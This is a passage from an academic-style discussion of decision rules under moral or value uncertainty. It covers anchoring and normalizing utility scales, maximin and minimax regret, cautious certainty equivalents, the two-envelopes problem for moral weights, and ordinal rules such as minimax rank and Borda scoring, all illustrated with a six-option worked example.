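The reference point can also vary, since the coverage result in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* requires only that the utopian point be an upper bound on the attainable returns. Suppose an engineer uses bounds of 20 for u1 and 10 for u2. With equal weights, the largest shortfalls are 10 for A, 16 for B and 18 for C, so the rule selects A instead of B. The engineer can still reach B with other weights, but an agent that applies the rule only once, with equal weights, will select A.

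Sometimes an engineer can keep several solutions instead of choosing one. *Few for Many* (2024) looks for a small set that includes at least one good solution for each objective. In the six-option example, the set of A and C has no shortfall under either hypothesis. An agent that must act on one option can't use this result, because it doesn't learn which hypothesis is true in time to choose between A and C.

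A worst-case rule over values needs one set of weights before it can select anything. The experiments with MOEA/D and NSGA-III support normalizing by the ideal and nadir points to cover a front, at least when the estimates of those points are good. They don't test whether losing 8 under u1 is as bad as losing 7 under u2, as the nadir weights imply. An agent could avoid assuming this by showing A, B and C to a person, but the person would then have to make the comparison.

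## Scales fixed by outcomes that every hypothesis values

An agent with nobody to ask could compare its hypotheses through outcomes that matter under all of them. It picks two reference outcomes, L and H, such that every hypothesis ranks H above L. It then gives L a score of 0 and H a score of 1 under each hypothesis, so that option a scores

(u_i(a) − u_i(L)) / (u_i(H) − u_i(L)).

This is *two-point anchoring*. Its zero and unit meet the conditions on z_i and s_i, so rescaling each hypothesis's utilities separately has no effect. L and H do not depend on which options are available. Range normalization uses the same formula, but its end points are the worst and best available options, which can differ between hypotheses and change with the menu.

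In the six-option example, suppose L and H are not on the menu, L scores 0 under both hypotheses, and H scores 20 under u1 and 10 under u2. The anchored scores under u1 and u2 are then 0.5 and 0.3 for A, 0.2 and 0.4 for B, and 0.1 and 1 for C. Maximin selects A and minimax regret selects C, as they do when u2 is doubled. Deleting D and E changes neither the scores nor the choices. If H scored 10 under both hypotheses, both rules would select B.

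### Asking about gambles

People who build decision aids have long used anchors to measure one person's utilities. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) set the scale with two *anchor outcomes*, giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, the utility of any other outcome x is the probability p at which the user finds x exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Users find it hard to name an exact p, so the program asks yes-or-no questions. A user who prefers x to the gamble with p = 0.6 has a utility for x of at least 0.6. The program recommends the outcome with the smallest maximum regret over all the utility functions that fit the answers.

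Anchored scores have the same meaning under every value hypothesis. In the example, A is as good as a 50% chance of H and otherwise L under u1, and as good as a 30% chance of H and otherwise L under u2. Maximin selects A because its lowest equivalent chance of H, 30%, is higher than the lowest for any other option.

Braziunas and Boutilier consider products with many attributes, and first measure each group of attributes on its own scale from 0 to 1. For a car, a buyer might rate colours on one scale and safety features on another. These ratings don't show whether the best colour matters as much as the best safety features. Comparing the two requires questions about complete cars, such as whether the buyer prefers a car with the best safety features and otherwise ordinary attributes to a gamble between the best and the worst car. Earlier work on regret-based elicitation omitted this step.

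Value hypotheses lack this connecting step. The buyer's preferences cover both colour and safety, but no single set of preferences covers two value hypotheses.

### Anchors in preference-robust optimization

Armbruster and Delage extended worst-case choice to uncertain utility functions in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*. A person's answers to a few questions about their preferences seldom determine their utility function, and relying on one plausible function ignores others close to it. Their approach, *preference-robust optimization*, keeps every function that fits the answers and selects the option with the highest worst-case expected utility across those functions.

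Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, let outcomes run from 0 to 1 and require u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 for every candidate utility function. Each question is about the sure outcome whose utility the candidates disagree on most. For example, if all the candidates are increasing and risk-averse, and none rises by more than 2 units of utility per unit of outcome, they disagree most about an outcome of 0.5, where their utilities run from 0.5 to 1. The person then chooses between 0.5 for sure and a 75% chance of 1, with 0 otherwise. Either choice halves that range. Chen and colleagues prove that, under moderate conditions, repeated questions narrow the set of candidates to the true function.

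*Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) sets u(a) = 0 and u(b) = 1 at the ends of the range of outcomes and says that this "does not affect the utility preferences". That is true of each candidate utility function alone, but the worst-case choice can depend on which two amounts serve as anchors. Suppose a person's utility from x dollars is either x (risk-neutral) or √x (risk-averse), and they can choose between $30 for sure and a 40% chance of $100.

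| Anchors | $30: risk-neutral, risk-averse | Gamble: risk-neutral, risk-averse | Maximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 and $100 | 0.30, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.40 | Gamble |
| $0 and $25 | 1.20, 1.10 | 1.60, 0.80 | $30 |

Both candidates rank $100 above $25 and $25 above nothing. But the risk-averse candidate assigns $25 half the value of $100, while the risk-neutral one assigns it a quarter. Moving the upper anchor from $100 to $25 therefore doubles the risk-averse scores and quadruples the risk-neutral ones.

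### Anchors that are also options

An agent might look for its anchors among the available options. In the six-option example, u1 and u2 strictly rank only four pairs of options the same way.

| Lower and upper anchor | Maximin selects | Minimax regret selects |
|---|---|---|
| S and B | B | C |
| S and C | C | A |
| D and A | A | A |
| E and A | A | A |

If the upper anchor is available and undominated, maximin selects it. The anchor scores 1 under every hypothesis, so another option can have a higher lowest score only if it is better than the anchor under all of them. Designating such an option as the anchor therefore already decides the choice. An agent that wants the scale to inform its choice has to take the upper anchor from outside the menu.

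### The two-envelopes problem

In the classic two-envelopes paradox, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other. Someone holding one of them reasons that the other is equally likely to contain half or twice as much, so it is worth 1.25 times as much on average and they should switch. After switching, they can use the same reasoning to conclude that they should switch back.

Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty* describes a similar puzzle about moral weights. Suppose we can spare either one human or two elephants some pain, and we give equal credence to two views. On the first, every individual counts equally. On the second, individuals count in proportion to their neurons, and an elephant has a quarter as many as a human (an outdated estimate, kept for simplicity). If we set the value of helping the human to 1 on both views, helping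 the elephants is worth 2 on the first and 1/2 on the second, an average of 1.25. If we instead set the value of helping the elephants to 1 on both views, helping the human is worth 1/2 on the first and 2 on the second, which also averages 1.25.

The puzzle disappears if we are unsure only about facts. Suppose that the amount of happiness is what matters, that a human's happiness is known to be 1, and that two elephants' combined happiness is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected happiness is then 1.25, compared with 1 for the human, whichever group we start from. Two moral views have no such shared quantity. Multiplying the brain-size view's values by 1,000 leaves its preferences unchanged but raises the averages to 500.5 for the human and 251 for the elephants. Reducing Suffering concludes that no expected-value calculation can settle the matter, and favors bargaining between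 the views.

Worst-case rules face the same problem. Suppose a human and a chicken have equal value under one hypothesis, while a human is worth a million chickens under another. The agent can save 1 human or 1,000 chickens, and saving none scores 0 under both hypotheses.

| Anchor | Option | Equal value | Human worth a million chickens | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | 1 human | 1 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
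| Human = 1 | 1,000 chickens | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Chicken = 1 | 1 human | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 999 |
| Chicken = 1 | 1,000 chickens | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |

Maximin recommends saving the human when the human's value is fixed at 1, and the chickens when a chicken's value is fixed at 1. Minimax regret makes the opposite recommendation in each case, as does MEC with equal credences.

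The second hypothesis's scale is a million times larger when the chicken's value is fixed than when the human's is. The first hypothesis's scale is the same either way, because it values humans and chickens equally. Fixing the human makes every score under the second hypothesis small, so the chickens' lowest score comes from that hypothesis and the largest regret comes from the first. Fixing the chicken makes those scores large, so the chickens' lowest score then comes from the first hypothesis and the largest regret from the second.

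Maximin again favours the anchored group. Saving that group has the same score under both hypotheses, whereas saving the other group scores higher under one and lower under the other, and maximin uses only the lower score. Minimax regret favours the other group when the hypotheses disagree widely. If saving the anchored group scores 1, the regret from saving the other group instead is at most 1, but the regret from saving the anchored group is unbounded because the other group's score has no upper limit. Range normalization over the three options gives a tie, since saving either group scores 1 under one hypothesis and 0.001 under the other.

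*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* argues, with some caveats, for fixing the human's weight. It expresses welfare in human-relative terms and appeals to the strength of our reasons to reduce human suffering. If that strength is the same under every hypothesis, the agent has a reason to use the first half of the table.

Choosing a zero is sometimes enough for maximin. In another case from Reducing Suffering, Jim has a happy childhood and dies of a painful cancer at 23. A traditional utilitarian thinks his life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering, and a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks the reverse. If both value his happiness at 10, his life scores 9 on the first view and −90 on the second. If they instead agree that his suffering is −1, it scores 9 and −0.9. The lower score is negative either way, but with equal credences the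 average is negative when the views share a value for happiness and positive when they share one for suffering.

Suppose an agent must decide whether to create such a life, and not creating it scores 0. Under maximin, the agent should not create it with either anchor, because one view scores the life below 0 in both cases. Under minimax regret, the agent should not create it with the first anchor, because the maximum regret is 90 for creating the life and 9 for not creating it. With the second anchor, those maximum regrets are 0.9 and 9, so the agent should create it.

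### Sure amounts of a common good

Two anchors fix only two points on each scale. If every hypothesis values the same divisible good, such as money, the agent can measure lotteries in amounts of that good. A lottery's *certainty equivalent* under a utility function is the sure amount with the same expected utility as the lottery. In the earlier example, a 40% chance of $100 is equivalent to $40 under the risk-neutral candidate and to $16 under the risk-averse one. A cautious agent uses the lower value, $16, so it takes the $30 instead of the gamble.

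Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, study this rule. The agent has a set W of utility functions over money, all continuous and strictly increasing, and values a lottery p at

V(p) = inf over v in W of v⁻¹(E_p[v]),

where E_p[v] is the expected utility of p under v, v⁻¹ converts utility back into money, and inf means the lowest value (or the limit, if no function in the set attains it). For example, someone who thinks that an even chance of $0 or $10,000 could be worth anything from $3,500 to $4,500 will pay at most $3,500 for it.

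Separate rescaling can't affect V. If we replace v by v′ = k·v + c, with k above 0, the certainty equivalent x′ satisfies

k·v(x′) + c = E_p[k·v + c] = k·E_p[v] + c,

so v(x′) = E_p[v], and x′ is the same amount as before. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues set every function to 0 at the lowest prize and 1 at the highest "without loss of generality", and for their rule the phrase is accurate. It would not be for the rule that Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, derives, which takes the lowest expected utility. Under that rule even a sure $30 has several values, as the table of anchors shows. Under the cautious rule, a sure $30 is worth $30 whichever function is right.

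Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences have this form exactly when they are complete, transitive and continuous, prefer more money to less, and satisfy *negative certainty independence*. This weakening of the independence axiom requires that if a lottery is at least as good as a sure amount, it remains so after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The converse may fail, because mixing can take away the appeal of a sure amount's certainty.

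Experiments suggest that people value certainty in this way. In one study, 80% of 95 subjects preferred 3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of 4,000. More than half of the subjects made that choice and also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. This pair of choices violates expected utility, because the second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Two utility functions, −exp(−0.0002x) and x^0.8, are enough to reproduce it. The 80% chance of 4,000 is then worth only 2,904, while the 20% chance is worth 535 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 530. The exponential function gives the lower value for the gamble in the first choice, and the power function gives the lower value for both gambles in the second.

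The cautious rule can also be derived from incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent is sure that one lottery is better than another only when every function in W agrees, and that it chooses the sure amount whenever it is unsure between a lottery and a sure amount. If its completed preferences are otherwise well behaved, it must follow the cautious rule. The rule therefore favours sure amounts much as maximin favours an anchor. *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022), by the same three economists, traces loss aversion to similar caution.

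A hypothesis's influence now depends on the shape of its utility function. A function that is less risk-averse than another in the set never changes V, because its certainty equivalents are never the lowest. So the risk-neutral candidate in the example has no influence on choices between gambles over money, whatever its scale.

### Sure amounts in the six-option example

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues consider only lotteries over money, but an agent can convert other options in the same way by finding, under each hypothesis, the amount of the common good that is as good as each option. Suppose that x units of the good, with x between 0 and 10, have utility x under u1 and √(10x) under u2.

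| Option | Equivalent amount under u1 | Equivalent amount under u2 | Lowest amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The agent selects C. Doubling u2 doubles its scores for both the options and the good, so the amounts stay the same. If the agent had used 0 and 10 units of the good as anchors, it would have divided the original scores by 10 and selected B. The results differ because most of the good's value under u2 comes from the first few units, so B's score of 4 is worth only 1.6 units.

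The cautious agent's decision still depends on which good is used as the common one. If the common good is human lives saved, 1,000 chickens are worth 1,000 humans under one hypothesis and a thousandth of a human under the other, so the agent saves the human. If the common good is chickens, saving the human may be worth as little as 1 chicken, so the agent saves the 1,000 chickens. Converting values into sure amounts removes arbitrary units but not the two-envelopes problem.

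Unlike the ordinary certainty equivalent, the *optimized certainty equivalent* depends on the scale of the utility function u. It assumes that someone takes an amount x out of an uncertain income now, and it adds x, in money, to the expected utility of what is left. Wu and Xu (2022), in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent*, point out that u and 100u represent the same preferences but can lead to completely different choices of x. They replace x with u(x), so that rescaling u no longer changes the best x. But when they take the worst case over a set of utility functions, rescaling only one of them can still change the best x.

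The proof that rescaling has no effect also assumes that people weight outcomes by their probabilities. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) studies people who distort probabilities, so that the weights on a gamble's loss and gain need not add up to 1. If the weights add up to 0.9, adding 10 to the value of every outcome raises the gamble's value by 9 but a sure amount's value by 10, which can reverse the person's preference between them. The zero point is therefore not arbitrary, and an anchor that moves it misrepresents the person's preferences.

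### Where no anchor is available

Some pairs of outcomes can't serve as anchors. In the six-option example, A and B can't be the anchors because u1 ranks A higher and u2 ranks B higher. Setting A to 1 and B to 0 under both would reverse the preferences that u2 represents. A and S don't work either, because u2 assigns them equal utility and the formula would divide by zero.

Near-indifference is harder to notice. Suppose H scores 20 under u1, as before, but only 0.1 under u2. The scores under u2 become 30 for A, 40 for B and 100 for C. Maximin now selects A, the best option under u1, because none of the three has its lowest score under u2 any longer. Minimax regret selects C, the best option under u2. When an anchor hardly matters under one hypothesis, that hypothesis has almost no effect on maximin but determines the choice under minimax regret.

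A scale based on sure amounts of a good requires more than two usable points, because every option must be equal in value to some amount of the good. If no sum of money can make up for killing an innocent person under a given theory, an option that involves such a killing has no equivalent amount under that theory. Treating the amount as minus infinity would give the theory a veto over the option, even if the agent thought the theory almost certainly false.

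Anchors are easiest to find when the hypotheses have much in common, as when two views about animals agree about humans. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* describes its argument as less convincing for comparisons between person-affecting views, which count only effects on particular people, and total utilitarianism, and between realism about consciousness and illusionism, which holds that conscious experience is not what it seems. The paper's reason is that these views may ground value in fundamentally different things. Both sides may then value a human life, but for such different reasons that it is hard to justify giving it a score of 1 under each.

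## Doubts about comparing value hypotheses, and rules that use only rankings

Some philosophers think that no shared outcome can justify a common scale, because nothing makes a unit of one moral theory equal to a unit of another. James Hudson raised the problem in 1989 and Edward Gracely in 1996, and John Broome has also expressed doubts. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argue against such comparisons and for a rule that doesn't need them. Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, goes further and doubts that moral uncertainty affects what anyone ought to do. (MITE, short for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is his name for MEC.)

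### The case against a common unit

A moral theory ranks options by its own standard, and its preferences fix neither a unit nor a zero, so any exchange rate between two theories has to come from somewhere else. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines a rule for an agent torn between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. The rule permits killing one person only if doing so saves at least seven. It is hard to see why seven would be the right number rather than six or twelve.

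Sepielli once proposed equating theories wherever they agree on the ratio between differences in value, but Hedden points out that this can lead to a contradiction. Total and average utilitarianism agree about worlds that contain one person, so we might give those worlds the same values under both. If the person's happiness is 10, 4 or 2, the worlds are worth 10, 4 and 2. Two-person worlds with the same levels of happiness are then worth 20, 8 and 4 on the total view, but 10, 4 and 2 on the average view. The theories also agree about the ratios between these two-person worlds: moving both people from 4 to 10 is three times the improvement of moving them from 2 to 4. Sepielli's proposal would therefore equate the theories on the two-person worlds too, which contradicts the different values they already have there.

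Comparisons between people have more evidence to support them than comparisons between theories. If two people undergo the same painful operation, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, they probably suffer about equally. Sepielli later looked for similar evidence in the links between moral concepts. If two theories recommend the same blame for an act, perhaps the reasons against it are equally strong on both. Hedden objects that on one of the theories nobody may ever deserve blame, because blame requires a kind of free will that nobody has. The reasons against murder could still be strong on that theory.

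### Theories that share a good

Tarsney replies that some theories have enough in common to be compared. Clara, for example, is certain that only consequences matter and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is good in itself. She divides her credence between a theory on which only pleasure counts and one on which beauty also counts and trades off against pleasure at a fixed rate. If a unit of pleasure has the same value on both theories, it can serve as the common unit. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option is its units of pleasure plus (1 − p) times its beauty, converted into units of pleasure at that rate.

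A shared good can also link theories indirectly. A theory on which only pleasure matters and one on which only knowledge matters become comparable if Clara has some credence in a third theory on which both matter. The exchange rates must be consistent, and a shared good must have the same value in each theory that includes it. The second condition can fail. Clara might think that if the pleasure-only theory is true, pleasure has value independently of anyone's attitudes, but that if the third theory is true, morality is just the pursuit of what people happen to value. She then has no reason to give a unit of pleasure the same value in both theories.

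This method yields differences but not the levels that maximin needs. Suppose Clara's town can build a concert hall, with 2 units of pleasure and 6 of beauty, or a park, with 4 of pleasure and none of beauty. If an outcome with no pleasure and no beauty scores 0 on both theories, the hall scores 2 and 8 and the park scores 4 and 4, so maximin selects the park. Minimax regret selects the hall, whose largest regret is 2, compared with 4 for the park. If we move the zero of the second theory to an outcome with 5 units of beauty, the scores become 2 and 3 for the hall and 4 and −1 for the park. Maximin now selects the hall, although a unit of pleasure is worth the same as before.

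An outcome that contains nothing of value is a natural zero for theories that add up goods, but using it as the zero has an odd effect on maximin. Suppose two theories differ only in that the second also counts beauty as good and ugliness as bad. Beauty raises an option's score only on the second theory, where the score is already at least as high as on the first, so it never counts in the option's favour. But ugliness counts in full against the option, because it lowers the score on the second theory alone.

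Tarsney calls a group of comparable theories a *comparability class*. Shared goods can be the basis for one, but so can a shared rule for acting under uncertainty. For example, David believes in absolute duties, such as keeping promises, and thinks a duty binds him whenever he is more than 50% confident that its conditions are met. If all the theories he considers share this rule, he could also apply it to uncertainty about morality, and avoid an act if he is more than 50% confident that it violates a genuine duty. He can then decide without comparing levels or differences of value. Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) generalizes this approach by using the content of the theories, including the claims that justify their values, to determine how an agent should compare them.

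The conclusion is only that some comparisons are possible, so the problem is no objection to taking moral uncertainty into account where they are. This helps a maximin agent less than an MEC agent, which might reasonably ignore an incomparable theory in which it has almost no credence. A maximin agent can't ignore such a theory, so a single one on the list leaves every option's lowest score undefined.

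### Comparisons inferred from decisions

Jacob Ross suggested in 2006 that we compare values across theories by starting from judgements about what an uncertain agent should do. Suppose the veggie wrap is better than the veal cutlet on Peter Singer's theory, and the veal is better on a traditional one. The claim that the difference is a hundred times as great on Singer's theory means, among other things, that someone unsure which theory is right should order the wrap if and only if their credence in Singer's theory is above 0.01.

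The same reasoning can set a unit in the six-option example. If an agent judges A and C equally choiceworthy when its credence is one half in each hypothesis, then A's lead of 8 under u1 must equal C's lead of 7 under u2. Stefan Riedener proved more generally that if each theory's preferences and our judgements about uncertain agents obey certain axioms of decision theory, then some choice of value functions makes MEC agree with all of those judgements.

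Hedden finds this circular if the comparisons were supposed to tell the agent what to do. MEC could still help to keep a set of judgements consistent, but he has few intuitions about what uncertain agents should do, except in extreme cases, and suspects the same is true of most readers. A constructivist can accept part of the criticism. On this view, which Riedener defends, there are no facts about how theories compare independently of uncertain agents. The comparisons result from ideal deliberation, guided by epistemic norms, about what to do under uncertainty. They don't have to explain the agent's judgements, but the deliberation still needs some judgements to work with.

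These comparisons are again only of differences, not levels. An agent could infer levels by interpreting its judgements through maximin instead, but that would presuppose maximin. For example, if the agent already knows the units, its judgement that B is the right choice limits where the zero of u2 can lie.

### Assigning utilities without theories

Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that agents stop dividing their credence among theories. An agent can instead consider how choiceworthy an option really is, whatever the true theory may be, and assign a credence to each possible value. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the resulting formula as

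E(a) = Σ_λ cr(u(a) = λ)·λ,

where u is the true choice-worthiness function and cr(u(a) = λ) is the credence that option a has the value λ. No comparison between theories appears in it.

Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, replies that leaving out the theories doesn't supply a common unit. He imagines someone who wonders whether to eat fish and trusts both Singer and the philosopher W. D. Ross. In this example, Singer recommends maximizing the expected value of a function F1, and Ross recommends doing so for a different function, F2. Averaging the two functions would be unjustified, because there is no reason to think that they use the same unit.

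The proposal works better when one person constructs all the hypotheses. Aboodi's second character, Inti, has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She first assumes that it hardly matters and gives eating the fish a value of 1, a morally neutral act 0, and avoiding the fish −1, because she would miss a meal she craves. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and keeps the same unit. Avoiding the fish still gets −1, because her disappointment is equally bad, but eating it gets −6. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, the expected value is −2.5 for eating the fish and −1 for avoiding it.

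Inti's numbers also provide levels, because she measures everything from a neutral act. Maximin therefore applies, and it selects avoiding the fish, whose lowest score is −1. Minimax regret also selects avoiding, which has a largest regret of 2, compared with 5 for eating. Without the neutral act, Carr's method would give only differences, since it defines the options' possible values relative to each other. Aboodi adds that Inti could attach a theory to each of her two hypotheses without making the comparison any less justified. The method depends on Inti having built both hypotheses with the same unit. Hypotheses that an agent takes from different experts or learns from different people seldom share a unit.

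### Full comparability and fanaticism

Some published proposals for maximin over moral theories don't try to answer the sceptic. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, study maximin over moral theories by assuming that levels, units and zeros are all comparable, which is more than maximin needs. Under this assumption, two sets of scores contain the same information only if one is the other multiplied by a single positive number.

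Their example is a firefighting robot that can enter one of two rooms. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is an even chance that four people are trapped in the left-hand room.

| Theory | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |

The robot chooses the right-hand room under both MEC and maximin, despite its 99% credence in utilitarianism. Szabo and colleagues prove that, for any initial set of theories and actions, we can add theories with arbitrarily little total credence that determine the ranking by themselves. Under maximin, a single new theory does this if all its scores are below every existing score. In the six-option example, a third hypothesis that gives S a score of −1 and every other option −2 makes maximin select S.

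Szabo and colleagues describe maximin as especially sensitive to "pessimistic" theories. If deontology had scored the rooms 1,000 and 2,000, the utilitarian scores would have been the lowest and the robot would have gone left. But adding 19,000 to the original deontological scores and dividing by 9 gives those same numbers, so they represent the same preferences. The pessimistic and optimistic versions of deontology differ only if levels of choice-worthiness are real, which Szabo and colleagues assume and a sceptic denies.

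Their preferred remedies are to trim the extreme scores before averaging, or to rank actions by their credence-weighted median score. The median resists fanaticism completely, but a theory with more than half the credence determines the ranking by itself. The median also isn't a worst-case rule, and it still requires comparing levels across theories, because finding the middle score means ordering scores from different theories.

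### Three ways to understand a normalization

Whether scepticism undermines a normalization depends on which of the three purposes in *Statistical normalization methods* it serves.

An agent can treat the scale as a fact about value, so that a score of 0.4 under u1 is really better than 0.3 under u2. Maximin then protects the agent against the worst outcome in the ordinary sense, but the claim about the scale can be false. Hedden imagines that we could create ten billion people on another planet who would be less happy than the average person on Earth by about the badness of a hangnail. Range normalization over this choice gives total and average utilitarianism equal stakes. Hedden sees no intuitive support for equal stakes, though he doesn't claim that more is at stake for total utilitarianism, since he rejects all such comparisons.

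The scale can also be a fair convention for theories that have no true exchange rate. The planet is then no counterexample, because there are no real stakes to misdescribe. Under this convention, choosing B because its lowest range-normalized score is 0.4 gives each hypothesis at least 40% of the distance from its worst option to its best, but it doesn't show that A would have led to a worse outcome. The convention therefore supports maximin as a way to compromise between hypotheses, and the argument from caution no longer applies directly.

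Finally, an agent may accept that the theories can be compared but override the comparison to stop one of them from dominating. If the firefighting robot divides its deontological scores by 10,000, they become −1 and −0.1, and maximin selects the left-hand room. But if deontology is true, the robot has knowingly accepted a loss of 9,000 to avoid a possible loss of 1, on a scale it considers correct. Szabo and colleagues reject this kind of rescaling because they think real theories differ enormously in what is at stake. Their median rule also overrides the stakes, but through the decision rule instead of the scale.

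### When a hypothesis supplies only an order

Some moral theories may only rank options, with no measure of how much better one is than another. A single such theory makes MEC unusable, because a position in a ranking can't be averaged with a number. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* questions whether anyone should take a purely ordinal theory seriously. Such a theory can imply that donating $5,000 to a malaria charity is better than donating $4,999, and that both are better than bombing a school, but not that the second option is only slightly worse than the first and the third far worse.

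The paper suggests that theories that seem merely ordinal are often imprecise. An imprecise theory corresponds to a set of utility functions, and a claim about value holds on the theory only if it is true of all of them. In the extreme case, the functions agree only on the order. Decision rules that can handle such theories are very permissive, usually excluding only dominated options. In the six-option example, this leaves the agent free to choose A, B or C.

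Rules that work directly with rankings can narrow the choice further. The table shows the results of applying five of them to the example. An option meets the threshold if it is better than the status quo, and percentiles are always measured against the original six options. The fourth rule uses a credence of one half in u1, and the fifth uses a credence just over one half.

| Rule | What it selects | Worst-case rule? | All six options | Without D and E |
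|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax rank | The option whose worst rank is best | Yes | A | B |
| Acceptability threshold | An option that meets a standard under every hypothesis | Yes, with two levels | B or C | B or C |
| Lowest percentile | The option that does best against a reference set under its least favourable hypothesis | Yes | A | A |
| Borda scoring | The option with the highest credence-weighted points for its ranks | No | A | B or C |
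| My Favourite Theory | An option permitted by the most credible theory | No | A | A |

### Choosing by the worst rank

An option's rank is one plus the number of options that are better under the same hypothesis, so tied options share a rank. The columns marked "without" show the ranks after we delete D and E.

| Option | Rank, u1 | Rank, u2 | Worst rank | Rank, u1, without | Rank, u2, without | Worst rank, without |
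|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| S | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 2 | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |
| E | 2 | 5 | 5 | – | – | – |

The rule is closely related to *fallback bargaining*, in which each party starts by accepting only its favourite option and then moves down its ranking, one place at a time, until everyone accepts the same option. With all six options, u1 first accepts only A and u2 only C. At second place, u1 also accepts D and E, and u2 also accepts B. At third place, u2 also accepts A, so the parties settle on A.

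Any change to a hypothesis's scores that preserves their order leaves the ranks unchanged. By Sen's result, minimax rank must therefore break one of Arrow's other conditions, and it breaks independence. A dominates D and E, but both lie between A and B under u1, so adding them moves B from second place to fourth. Unlike plain minimax regret, minimax rank can change its choice between A and B when dominated options are added.

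Removing dominated options in advance doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the menu contains A, B and C, so minimax rank selects B. Now add two variants of A, one scoring 10.1 and 2.9 and the other 9.9 and 3.1. No option dominates another. The three versions of A take the first three places under u1 and push B down to fourth. The second variant is third under both hypotheses, so the rule selects it. Someone who wants A or something close to it can therefore get it by describing A in several slightly different ways.

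The result even depends on how ties are counted. If D and E take up only one place between them, B moves up to third under u1 and ties with A. The hypotheses don't determine how many places a tie should occupy.

Minimax rank compares levels across value hypotheses, though it may appear not to. It selects A because it counts third place under u2 as better than fourth place under u1. A sceptic who denies that B's score of 4 under u1 can be compared with A's score of 3 under u2 has no more reason to accept that equal ranks under the two hypotheses are equally good.

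The rule also discards information that a sceptic can accept. Suppose that the utilities of A, S, D and E under u2 each fall by a million. The order stays the same, so minimax rank still selects A. But the gap between B and A under u2 grows from a sixth of the gap between C and B to more than 160,000 times that gap. A sceptic can accept this ratio because it compares gaps within u2 and requires no comparison with u1.

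### Thresholds and percentiles

Many moral theories already separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, note that good and bad come in degrees but right and wrong don't. An agent that chooses an option every theory permits follows maximin, where permitted acts score 1 under each theory and all others score 0.

A threshold can represent theories that no utility function fits. Hedden describes a theory on which someone may keep $1,000 or give it to charity, but if they give it, they must send it online instead of by post because it arrives sooner. Keeping the money and giving online are both permitted when they are the only options, and so are keeping the money and giving by post. If we express "both are permitted" as equal utility, both ways of giving must have the same utility as keeping the money, and therefore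 as each other. But the theory requires giving online over giving by post. An agent that considers only which acts are permitted in the present choice avoids this problem.

The comparison between theories now depends on where each threshold is set. If an option must be better than the status quo under both hypotheses, B and C pass. If it must be at least as good, A, B, C and S pass. If it must be among the three highest-ranked options, only A passes. A demanding theory may permit just one act in most situations. If no option passes under every theory, all the options tie at 0. The agent could then maximize its credence that the chosen act is permitted, but that is no longer a worst-case rule.

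Percentiles preserve more of each ranking. An option's percentile under a hypothesis is the share of policies in a reference set that are no better than it under that hypothesis. Sprumont considered a similar measure for lotteries. If the reference set is the six options, equally weighted, the lowest percentile across the hypotheses is 67% for A, 50% for B and 33% for C. Deleting D and E from the menu doesn't change these numbers if both options stay in the reference set.

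As with a broad range or variance, someone has to choose that set and its weights. Suppose D and E have a combined weight of w, and A, B, C and S share the rest equally. A's lowest percentile is then (1 + w)/2 and B's is 3(1 − w)/4, so the rule selects A if w is above one fifth and B if it is below. In long tasks, nearly all random policies may fail. Any competent policy then beats almost all of them under every hypothesis, and a sample of policies may be too small to separate the good ones.

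### Borda scoring and My Favourite Theory

Borda scoring, a voting method, gives an option one point for each option it beats under a hypothesis and half a point for each tie, then adds up the points, weighted by credence. MacAskill and colleagues' chapter on ordinal theories develops the analogy between theories and voters. With equal credences, A averages 3.75 points in the example, while B and C average 3. If D and E are removed, B and C tie at 2 and A has 1.75. B wins outright if the credence in u1 is between 0.5 and 0.6, although MEC never selects it.

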